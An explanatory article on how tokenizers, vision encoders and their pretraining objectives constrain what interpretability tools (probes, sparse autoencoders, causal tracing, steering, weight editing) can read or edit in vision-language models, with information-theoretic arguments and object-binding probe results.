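# How upstream component choices limit what downstream interpretability can see

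## Which parts are fixed early, and what do interpretability tools read?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent, where the network stores a piece of knowledge, and how to change that knowledge without breaking the rest. Most of their methods start from a finished model, after developers have already made many choices. The developers have picked a rule for splitting text into pieces, and they have usually reused a network that somebody else trained to turn images into numbers. Whoever trained that network chose the quantity that its training optimised. Upstream components are the parts and settings that developers fix before they train or study the rest of the system. A downstream tool is any method that a researcher applies to the finished model to read, locate or change what it represents, and it can only work with the structure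 that the upstream components left behind.

### One photograph and one sentence

Suppose a user gives a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) a photograph of the Space Needle and types, "This tower is 605 feet tall. Which city is it in?" Gemma 3, a family of open models Google released in 2025, is a convenient example because its parts are cleanly separate.

The tokenizer, a fixed program, first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units for which the model has vectors. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Developers can also add rules by hand. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next generation of the family,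 describes a tokenizer that has 262,000 entries and splits digits, so "605" enters the model as 6, 0 and 5. The Gemma team took this tokenizer from Google's Gemini models. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) describes such reuse as common practice and adds that many practitioners could not afford to retrain a model from scratch around a better tokenizer.

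Changing a trained model's tokenizer is expensive because every later layer was trained with the existing embeddings, the learned vectors for each token, as its input. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Liquid AI enlarged the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 65,000 to 128,000 entries. The team copied the embeddings of the 63,151 old tokens that carried over and started each new token's embedding at the average of the embeddings of its old pieces. They then trained the new embeddings alone on 600 billion tokens, and the whole model on another 400 billion. When they tried training everything at once, parts that already worked got worse. This was easier than replacing the vocabulary outright, since the new vocabulary extended the old one. Outright replacement needs extensive further pretraining,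 according to earlier findings cited in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025). *Bolmo* (2025) shows that it is possible by converting existing models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from tokens to raw bytes.

Gemma 3 resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch is a list of 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix turns into a vector. The vectors then pass through the encoder, a transformer with about 400 million parameters, whose attention layers mix information between patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the system then averages the patch vectors in blocks, leaving 256, and a single matrix, the connector, maps each of these to the width of the language model's own vectors. Each of the 256 resulting visual tokens represents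 a square of 56 by 56 pixels, plus whatever attention has mixed in from elsewhere in the picture.

Gemma 3's encoder is a version of SigLIP, which Google researchers had trained earlier for a different purpose. The Gemma team adapted it on data from visual assistant tasks. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), they then shared one copy across the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter models and kept it frozen, so its weights did not change while the language models trained. Replacing the encoder requires retraining the connector and probably much of the language model, which has adapted to the old vectors. Training a new encoder is also a large project. SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, for example, was trained on 40 billion image-text samples.

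Developers no longer routinely freeze the vision encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards updating it along with the language model, though most developers still pretrain it separately. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is typical in that its encoder starts from published SigLIP 2 weights. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the first training stage updates only the connector, on 67 billion tokens, and the next trains the whole model on about a trillion. Replacing the connector therefore takes relatively little compute. A few systems don't inherit an encoder at all. Kimi K3 trains its own from scratch together with the language model, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder and uses one matrix to project raw patches directly into the language model. That Gemma model may still form something like an encoder, since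 *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) identifies early-to-middle layers in it that do the same job.

Once past the connector, patches and words are the same sort of object. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors simply take their places in the context like the embeddings of any other token. Every position now has one running vector, and each layer of the language model makes two additions to it. Attention adds information drawn from other positions, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on that position alone:

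x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′).

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The layers only add to it, so the final vector is a sum of their contributions, and many tools rely on that fact. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into a score for each entry in the vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "Seattle" scores highest. In Qwen3-VL, however, the image comes in at several points, because the model adds vectors from three depths of its encoder at the first three layers of the language model.

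### The main pretraining objectives

The pretraining objective is the quantity a network is first trained to optimise. It matters here because nothing else in training pushes the network to encode a property of the input in its vectors, or to keep it there.

In supervised classification, people label each image with one of a fixed set of categories (1,000 in the usual version of the ImageNet collection), and the network learns to give the right label a high probability. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) notes that such labels emphasize which object is present and make too little use of fine attributes and context.

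Image-caption matching uses captions from the web instead. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. SigLIP does the same with a simpler loss, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. *SigLIP 2* (2025) adds caption writing and, for the last fifth of training, two of the label-free methods described next.

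Self-supervised learning needs neither labels nor captions. In DINOv2, a student network and a teacher network receive different views of the same picture, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the student. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) adds a term called Gram anchoring, which stops the patch-level vectors from degrading over long training runs. *UltraBench 2* (2026) gives the size of DINOv3's training set as 1.689 billion images. A masked autoencoder hides a large share of the patches and learns to fill in the missing pixels. Meta's I-JEPA also hides regions, but it predicts the vectors that an encoder would produce for them, so it does not have to reproduce every pixel accurately.

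Language models learn by next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the earlier ones, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. In a vision-language model, the context also includes visual tokens, but the model usually still predicts only text.

### How the tools work

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. For a vector h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts only W and b, not the model, and requires vectors from labelled examples, such as a thousand photographs each marked "day" or "night". A linear probe assumes that a flat boundary in the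 vector space separates the answers. High accuracy shows that this probe can extract the property from the vector, but not that the model ever does so, and a sufficiently flexible probe may learn the task by itself.

The logit lens needs no labels. It takes a vector from the middle of the language model and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a reading of the vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of such methods, identifies the main assumption as being that the intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as the final ones. The reading is also limited to entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. This matters for everything upstream, since an image encoder on its own has no such vocabulary to score against.

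Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the observation that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network packs more concepts into its vectors than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. An SAE tries to unpack them. From a vector x it computes a much longer list of activations a, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions weighted by a. Training minimises

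‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and the second term pushes most activations to zero. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it stands for one concept. The method takes a large stock of vectors from one layer and no labels; a person or another model has to name the features afterwards. It assumes that a few directions really do add up to each vector, and whatever the reconstruction misses drops out of the analysis. SAEs work on encoders as well as on language models. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), for example, trains them on Gemma 3's frozen encoder.

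Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, intervenes in a language model's computation to find where the model stores facts. In one of their examples, the researcher runs the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves all the internal states. A second run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls sharply. The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved state at one layer and one position. The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" with the restoration minus the probability without it. The method requires a prompt with a known answer, a way to corrupt the subject, and full access to the activations. It also assumes that the fact passes through states that each matter on their own. If a photograph of the Space Needle replaces the name, the subject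 is spread over some or all of 256 visual tokens instead of a few text tokens. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 34 layers, so the researcher would have 8,704 states to restore, each in a separate run.

The remaining two tools change the model's behaviour. In activation steering, a researcher collects residual-stream vectors from prompts that show a trait and from prompts that show its opposite, then subtracts the second set's average from the first's. The difference is a direction v. At run time the researcher adds αv to the residual stream, where α sets the strength. SAE features can also serve as directions. Steering assumes that the trait corresponds to a direction and that this direction does not overlap much with those of other traits. If two directions do overlap, steering one trait also changes the other.

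Weight editing makes the change permanent. It starts with a chosen location in the network, a new behaviour ("The Space Needle is in Rome") and a set of texts on which the model should behave as before. It then solves for a small change to the weights at that location that produces the new behaviour while affecting the model's behaviour on those texts as little as possible. This assumes that the location is right. Zhang and colleagues warn that editing the wrong subset of weights may fall short or have brittle side effects.

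### Locating in the input and locating in the network

People use "locate" in two senses. One is locating in the input, which means finding which part of the image or text a feature or an answer responds to. The result is often a heat map in which, for example, the saucer-shaped top of the tower lights up and the sky stays dark. Researchers can draw one from a feature's activation at each patch, or from gradients, which measure how much the answer would shift if a token's embedding changed slightly. The upstream components determine the map's resolution. A map over Gemma 3's visual tokens has 256 cells, and a map over text has one cell per token.

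Locating information in the network means finding which layers, positions or weights carry it. Causal tracing does this, as does training one probe per layer and comparing their accuracy. Success at locating information in the network implies little about success at locating it in the input, and vice versa. A researcher may know exactly which patches produced the answer "Seattle" without knowing which weights link the tower to the city. Weight editing depends on knowing the location in the network, which a heat map does not show.

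### Three ways to come up empty

How far each early choice determines what later tools can read, locate and edit depends on why a tool fails. A tool can fail for three reasons, which look much alike from outside.

The information a tool looks for may be lost before it reaches the model's layers. Gemma 3's encoder accepts only square images of one size, and its developers report that resizing can make text unreadable and small objects disappear, so they added a step that crops the image. If a street sign disappears before the image is divided into patches, the later layers cannot recover it, and neither can a tool that works on their vectors.

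The information may also be present in a form that the tool cannot read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed as a picture and as raw hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. Similarly, a linear probe cannot detect a property that the vectors encode only non-linearly. Its score falls to chance, just as it would if the property were absent.

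Finally, the model may not use information that a probe can read. A probe on the residual stream might distinguish day from night in every photograph while the model answers questions about the time of day from their wording alone. Probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information, so the researcher has to intervene, for instance by pushing the vector along the direction the probe found, and check whether the answer changes.

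## Can a later tool recover what an earlier component discarded?

If an encoder's output carries no information about some property of a photograph, no tool that works only on that output can recover the property. This follows from a theorem in information theory. But later parts of a system usually receive more than the encoder's output, and a tool can miss information that is still there. A failed probe or edit therefore doesn't prove that the system has lost the information.

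### The data processing inequality

The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a property Y before anyone looks at the data. For a fair coin it is 1 bit. H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty left after someone sees Z. The mutual information, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), is how much Z reduces the uncertainty.

Now consider the chain

Y → X → Z → T,

where Y is the property (say, the name on a street sign), X is the photograph, Z is the encoder's output and T is the output of a tool, such as a probe's guess or a list of active SAE features. The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Someone who already has Z therefore learns nothing more about Y from T, which in symbols is I(Y;T|Z) = 0. The data processing inequality states that

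I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;Z).

The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, splits the information that Z and T jointly carry about Y in two ways:

I(Y;Z,T) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;T|Z) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;Z|T).

Since I(Y;T|Z) is zero and I(Y;Z|T) cannot be negative, I(Y;T) cannot exceed I(Y;Z). By the same argument, the encoder's output cannot carry more information about Y than the photograph did.

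Fano's inequality uses the remaining uncertainty about Y, H(Y|Z), to set a minimum error rate for any guess based on Z. If Y has two possible values, the error rate e satisfies H₂(e) ≥ H(Y|Z), where H₂(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For example, if the encoder leaves half a bit of uncertainty, every tool that guesses Y from Z is wrong at least 11% of the time.

Whether an encoder has lost information depends on which property you want to recover. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives the example of a coin that has one of two biases. The number of heads in a series of tosses preserves all the information the tosses contain about the bias, although it discards their order. Similarly, an encoder could discard most of a photograph and still keep all the information about which caption belongs to it.

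### What a prompt or training can add

The inequality assumes that the tool receives nothing but Z. In a vision-language model, the later layers also receive a prompt. If S stands for this side information, the chain becomes Y → (Z,S) → T, and the same proof gives

I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;Z,S) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;S|Z).

In the Space Needle example, the user's sentence gives the tower's height. A language model that has learned which tower is 605 feet tall could answer "Seattle" even if the encoder's output were blank. A probe on the model's later layers might then read "Seattle" from the residual stream, although the encoder sent nothing about the tower.

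Side information can also combine with Z to reveal something that neither reveals alone. Tulsiani's example uses two independent fair bits and their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The XOR alone gives no information about either bit, but anyone who has the XOR and one of the bits can work out the other. Similarly, an encoder's output could look useless until it is combined with a prompt, and a researcher who tested the two separately would miss the information they provide together.

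Whether a trained model's weights belong in S depends on what the observer already knows. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that Shannon's theory assumes an observer who already knows the true probabilities, so further samples of data give that observer no information. For that observer the weights add nothing either, since they are the same for every photograph. Suppose an encoder drops colour but keeps shape, and the language model correctly answers that a banana is yellow. The shape already carried information about the colour, because most bananas are yellow, and the weights let the model use it. For an observer who does not know what colour bananas are, the weights do add information, and in that sense they belong in S.

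Either way, the model is guessing the colour from what is typical, and it will be wrong about a green banana. Language models can fill in weak visual input this way, so a correct answer is poor evidence of what the encoder preserved. A better test keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the property, for instance by recolouring the banana. If the encoder's output stays exactly the same, the distribution of the model's answers must too.

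### Language models that lose nothing

For text, by contrast, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier ones, almost surely give different prompts different vectors at the last token. The squared distance between two prompts' vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights at which the distance is not zero. Random initialisation has probability zero of landing in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

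The team also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no pair with the same vector. Their algorithm exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the vectors at a single layer of GPT-2 Small. They conclude that a probe that fails on such a model does not fail because information is missing.

This guarantee applies only after tokenization and only to text inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. Visual tokens do not come from a fixed vocabulary, so the theorem does not cover them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary input vectors, because several of their operations map different vectors to the same result. Resizing also turns many different photographs into the same smaller one. Even when vectors differ, they can be very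 close together, and in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance between the vectors for two prompts was 0.001.

### Usable information

If every prompt has its own vector, the vector carries exactly as much information about any property of the prompt as the prompt itself. Mutual information therefore cannot explain why probes work better at some layers than at others. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using vectors averaged over positions. The probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, although information about the label cannot increase from layer to layer.

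Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve this by limiting the observer. They choose a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(Y|Z)].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no Z. The usable information is the difference,

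I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information. If Z and Y are independent, it is zero for every V.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a program that only analyses ordinary language can predict the topic only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information for that program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to training data and measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from it.

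### What does a probe measure?

Researchers disagreed for several years about which of these quantities a probe should estimate. Hewitt and Liang worried that an accurate probe might have learned the task by itself (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. As a control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these assignments, which a probe can only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real and control scores selectivity. By that measure the linear probe is much better (26.0 points against 4.5), although the two are about equally accurate on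 the real task.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They argue that probing should estimate mutual information, and that a probe's log loss gives only a lower bound on it:

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average log loss).

The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train. But if a model gives every sentence its own vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal only facts about language.

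Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared the vectors of BERT, a language model from Google, with a simpler method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information, because the word itself can be recovered from them. Yet for parts of speech in Turkish, the estimate of the information in BERT's vectors was 4.2% lower. They attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, and suggest that the field should study how easy information is to extract.

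Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". A representation that assigns each sentence an arbitrary unique number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but would be far less useful. They propose estimating usable information instead, and measuring only what a representation adds to a baseline. The researcher gives one probe the baseline and the representation, gives another the baseline alone, and subtracts the second score from the first. With ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline, the advantage of its first contextual layer over its second on coarse parts of speech fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. A researcher could use the same method on a vision-language model, with the prompt as the baseline, to estimate what the image adds.

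In the same year, Pimentel and Cotterell revised the position Pimentel and colleagues took in 2020. They define a measure that depends on how much labelled data the probe has, and show that under certain conditions it approaches usable information as the data grows. By then the dispute was mainly about which quantity to report. Both quantities are relevant here because mutual information determines whether an encoder has discarded a property, and usable information determines whether a particular kind of tool can read it.

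### Three encoders for two bits

Suppose, for example, that each photograph shows one dot, which is blue (c = 0) or red (c = 1) and on the left (p = 0) or on the right (p = 1). All four combinations are equally likely, so colour and position are independent. Encoder A outputs only the colour, c. Encoder B outputs c and q = c XOR p. Encoder C outputs c and p.

| Photograph | c | p | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
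|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dot, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blue dot, right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Red dot, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Red dot, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Encoder A's output is independent of the position, so a full bit of uncertainty remains and no probe can predict the position with better than 50% accuracy.

Encoder B preserves the position completely, since p = c XOR q. A logistic regression, the standard linear probe, computes the probability of "right" as σ(w₁c + w₂q + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If all three parameters are zero, it outputs 1/2 for every photograph, and its loss is 1 bit. The errors (prediction minus p) for the four rows of the table are then +½, −½, +½ and −½. The slope of the loss with respect to b is proportional to the sum of these errors, which is zero. The slopes for w₁ and w₂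 are proportional to the sums over the rows with c = 1 and q = 1 respectively, and each of those pairs also contains one +½ and one −½. Because the loss is convex and all its slopes are zero at this point, this is the global minimum. The best logistic regression therefore outputs 1/2 everywhere, and the linearly usable information about position is zero.

A probe with two hidden units recovers the position exactly:

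p = max(0, c + q) − 2·max(0, c + q − 1).

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but little usable information. Similarly, a periodic pattern in a model's number vectors can be visible without being linearly readable.

The choice of score matters even in this small example. The linear rule "right, unless both numbers are 0" is correct for three of the four photographs, so a linear classifier chosen for accuracy would score 75%, while logistic regression detects nothing. A probe with two hidden units could learn the positions perfectly, but it could learn random labels for the four photographs just as well, so its selectivity would be zero even though the numbers do encode the position.

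With encoder C, a linear probe reads the position perfectly. But if the next part of the system uses only the first number, changing the second number from "left" to "right" won't change the system's output.

### Reading failures and successes

A logistic regression gives the same result for encoder A, which has lost the position, and for encoder B, which has kept all of it. A failed probe therefore shows only that this class of probe, with this amount of training data, did not extract the property. If stronger probes also fail, loss becomes more plausible, especially if the same probes succeed on the raw photographs. These failures can't prove loss, because each probe gives only a lower bound on the information.

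Comparing the encoder's outputs directly is more conclusive. Encoder A gives identical outputs for a red dot on the left and one on the right, so no tool that uses only those outputs can tell the two apart. Encoder B gives different outputs. Real encoders rarely produce identical vectors for two photographs, so the researcher also has to check whether the differences are large and consistent enough to indicate the property.

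A probe that succeeds on new examples shows that its input contains information about the property. If the probe sits in the language model, that input may include the prompt, so the information may have come from there rather than from the encoder. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for one such correlate, a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will lead to a correct answer, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled among states from the same position, which preserves that correlation. The real probes scored higher than these controls in all 50 cases at the layers studied.

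Even when a well-controlled probe recovers information, the model may not use it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, built a probe with the same structure as one of BERT's attention heads, to measure how much such a head could extract. The probe recovered up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about a sentence's grammatical structure. But none of BERT's own heads produced attention patterns that closely resembled that structure, though several heads might each use part of it.

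A failed edit is hard to interpret because it can have several causes. With encoder C, the edit fails because the next part ignores the position, so a better encoder would not help. But the edit would also fail if the encoder stored the position twice and the next part read the copy that wasn't edited. With encoder B, the edit itself can be wrong. Adding 1 to q moves a blue dot from left to right, but moving a red dot from left to right requires subtracting 1, so no single steering direction works for both. Changing only c to recolour the dot also moves it to the other side.

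A researcher can first check that a probe known to work on the original vectors recovers the new position from the edited ones. If it does, but the system's answers to questions about position stay the same, the later parts are probably not using that copy of the information.

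## What does a vision encoder's training objective leave to be found?

Encoders with different pretraining objectives may leave different things for a probe or an SAE to find. The cleanest test would be to train the same network several times on the same images, changing only the objective, and apply the same tool to each copy. This is expensive, so most researchers download encoders that companies have published. Those encoders usually differ in their training images too. According to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, DINOv2 was trained on LVD-142M, a set of 142 million images, and SigLIP on the English image-text pairs in Google's WebLI collection. If a tool finds something in only one of them, the cause could be the objective, the images or both.

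### Which patches belong to the same object?

Suppose a photograph shows two deer, one partly in front of the other. The encoder cuts it into patches, most of which contain only a bit of fur or grass. If the encoder represents the deer as two separate objects, the relationships between the patch vectors must reflect this. Psychologists call the grouping of an object's parts and features binding.

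Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to detect binding. It takes the vectors x and y of two patches from the same photograph and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b).

The probe is quadratic because it multiplies entries of x by entries of y, and W holds the trained weights of these products. Li and colleagues also tried a linear probe, σ(w·x + w·y + b), which did clearly worse. It scores each patch separately and adds the two scores, so it cannot capture whether the patches match, as in the XOR problem. A researcher who used only linear probes would have badly underestimated what these encoders represent.

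A probe might also succeed by labelling what each patch shows (for example, "deer") and comparing the labels. Li and colleagues therefore trained other probes that first assign each patch to a category or to a particular object, then compare the assignments. From the middle layers on, the quadratic probe also beat these.

They used photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. A simple distance rule, which answers "same" whenever the vectors of two patches lie closer together than a learned threshold, reaches 77.16%. The quadratic probe's best results were:

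| Encoder | Pretraining | Best accuracy | Points above 72.6% | Depth of best layer (1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | self-supervised | 90.2% | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | self-supervised | 88.8% | 16.2 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2-Base | self-supervised | 87.5% | 14.9 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Small | self-supervised | 86.7% | 14.1 | 1.00 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 11.6 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | image-caption matching | 82.9% | 10.3 | 0.65 |
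| MAE ViT-Large | filling in masked pixels | 76.3% | 3.7 | 0.13 |

The masked autoencoder (MAE) did slightly worse than the distance rule, which has only one trained number. Network size is unlikely to explain the ranking, because the four DINOv2 models score within 3.5 points of each other and even the smallest beats the much larger CLIP.

Li and colleagues offer a reason for each success. DINOv2 trains on different views of the same picture, which favours features that stay constant across an object. Labels and captions name objects, so training on them should also make the representations of an object's patches more similar. But a masked autoencoder can often fill in a missing patch from the colours and textures around it, which may be why it binds patches of the same object so poorly.

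This comparison holds the probe, the photographs and the patch grid fixed, and four of the encoders are the same size. But DINOv2 processes the whole picture at 518 by 518 pixels, while CLIP accepts only 224 by 224, so Li and colleagues matched the grid by enlarging the picture for CLIP and cutting it into tiles. If a bus spans several tiles, CLIP's attention can't connect the front of the bus to the back. This may explain some of DINOv2's lead over CLIP, but not why MAE falls behind CLIP and the supervised network, since all three use the smaller input size.

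The training images also differ. MAE and the supervised network come closest to a fair comparison because both were trained on ImageNet, though the supervised network used a larger version. The 7.9-point gap between them is probably the best evidence in the table that the objective itself matters.

### How far does binding reach?

Most same-object pairs are near neighbours in the picture, and a probe that did no more than link neighbouring patches would already get many of them right. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance d between two patches of the same object, counted in patches. The probability of "same object" roughly follows

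P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

so it falls quickly at first and then levels off at c. For DINOv3 on ADE20K's largest objects, it drops from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 apart. The curves for objects of different sizes nearly coincide, which means that the distance matters and the object's size does not. All three kinds of probe that Singal tried showed the decline, though its steepness varied a lot between them.

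Singal also compared three large encoders on a second set of photographs, COCO, using one layer and one probe for each. The range λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP. MAE had almost no signal to measure. Its probe ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 54% of the time, compared with 85% for CLIP's probe and 50% for guessing. Singal describes CLIP's signal as comparable in strength to DINO's, which fits the suspicion that the tiles put CLIP at a disadvantage in the earlier comparison. As in that comparison, the encoders are the same size but were trained on different images.

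The probe correctly links 97.5% of same-object pairs when the object covers two to four patches, but only 61.6% when it covers 64 or more. A researcher who used it to outline a bus would probably get only the part of the bus around the starting point.

The part of the signal that does not fade seems to reflect the object's category. When two patches belong to different objects, the probe is 12 to 13 points less likely to tell them apart if the objects are of the same category. A simple similarity threshold shows a gap of only about 5 or 6 points, so the trained probe is picking up category as well as plain resemblance. This makes the reported 90% accuracy weaker evidence that the probe distinguishes individual objects. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reconstructs the original protocol and finds that only 1.0% of the pairs involve two objects of the same category, so a probe could fail on all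 of those pairs and lose very little accuracy.

Li and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they showed DINOv2-Large a picture of two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. The probe kept the cars apart in the middle layers but treated them as one object in the last layers. The position of each patch also became harder to read from the vectors at about layer 21 of 24, and Li and colleagues suggest that the network drops positions once it no longer needs them. However, *Objects as Addresses* reports that some attention heads in late layers still separate identical objects when the probe no longer can, so the information is still there in a form that the probe does not extract.

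Proximity and category don't fully explain the probe's results. *I Walk the Line* (2026) trained similar probes on images of two copies of the same random blob, identical in shape, colour and texture. The probes did better on intact blobs than on blobs whose patches had been shuffled, which suggests that the encoders also represent the continuity of an object's border.

To test whether the encoder uses this binding signal, Li and colleagues took the component of each vector that the probe relies on, at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, and shuffled it among the picture's patches. They then trained new classifiers on the altered vectors to outline individual objects. The score for this task fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average component of its true object, the score rose to 37.0. These results suggest that later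 computations depend on the binding signal. But shuffling may also damage other information that shares those directions, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

The two studies show that the usual probes cannot work out object outlines from a masked autoencoder, but the information may still be there. The model has to retain a good deal about the visible pixels to fill in the hidden ones, and a stronger probe could perhaps work out the outlines from that.

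### Rebuilding the photograph

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the entire photograph rather than a single property such as binding. They trained a network on 115,000 COCO photographs to rebuild each image from a frozen encoder's final patch vectors, minimising the squared error in the pixels. This measures usable information, meaning what the rebuilding network can extract from the vectors, so a blurry result does not prove that the encoder discarded the detail.

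The vectors are large enough to hold the information in the image. A base-sized CLIP encoder turns a 224 by 224 photograph into 196 vectors of 768 numbers each, for a total of 150,528 numbers, the same number as the photograph contains.

Allakhverdov and colleagues focus on SigLIP and SigLIP 2 because they have the same architecture, the same size (93 million parameters) and versions at the same four resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels. SigLIP is trained to match images with captions, and SigLIP 2 adds caption writing, self-distillation (DINOv2's student-teacher method) and the prediction of masked regions. They scored each reconstruction by running it and the original image through a separate encoder and comparing the two resulting vectors. SigLIP 2's reconstructions were better at every resolution, with either CLIP or a larger SigLIP 2 as the scoring encoder.

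Of the comparisons between published encoders, SigLIP against SigLIP 2 comes closest to isolating the objective, but their training also differs in other ways. SigLIP was trained on the English part of WebLI, and SigLIP 2 on a multilingual part. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) describes SigLIP 2 as an upgrade of the whole training recipe, including new engineering techniques. Even if the objectives do explain the difference, SigLIP 2 added three at once, so this comparison can't show which one helped.

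Allakhverdov and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹²³ for tests on 1,000 images. These rule out chance, but a small but very consistent advantage would produce them just as easily as a large one. The score also compares high-level vectors, so it may not reflect fine detail such as small print.

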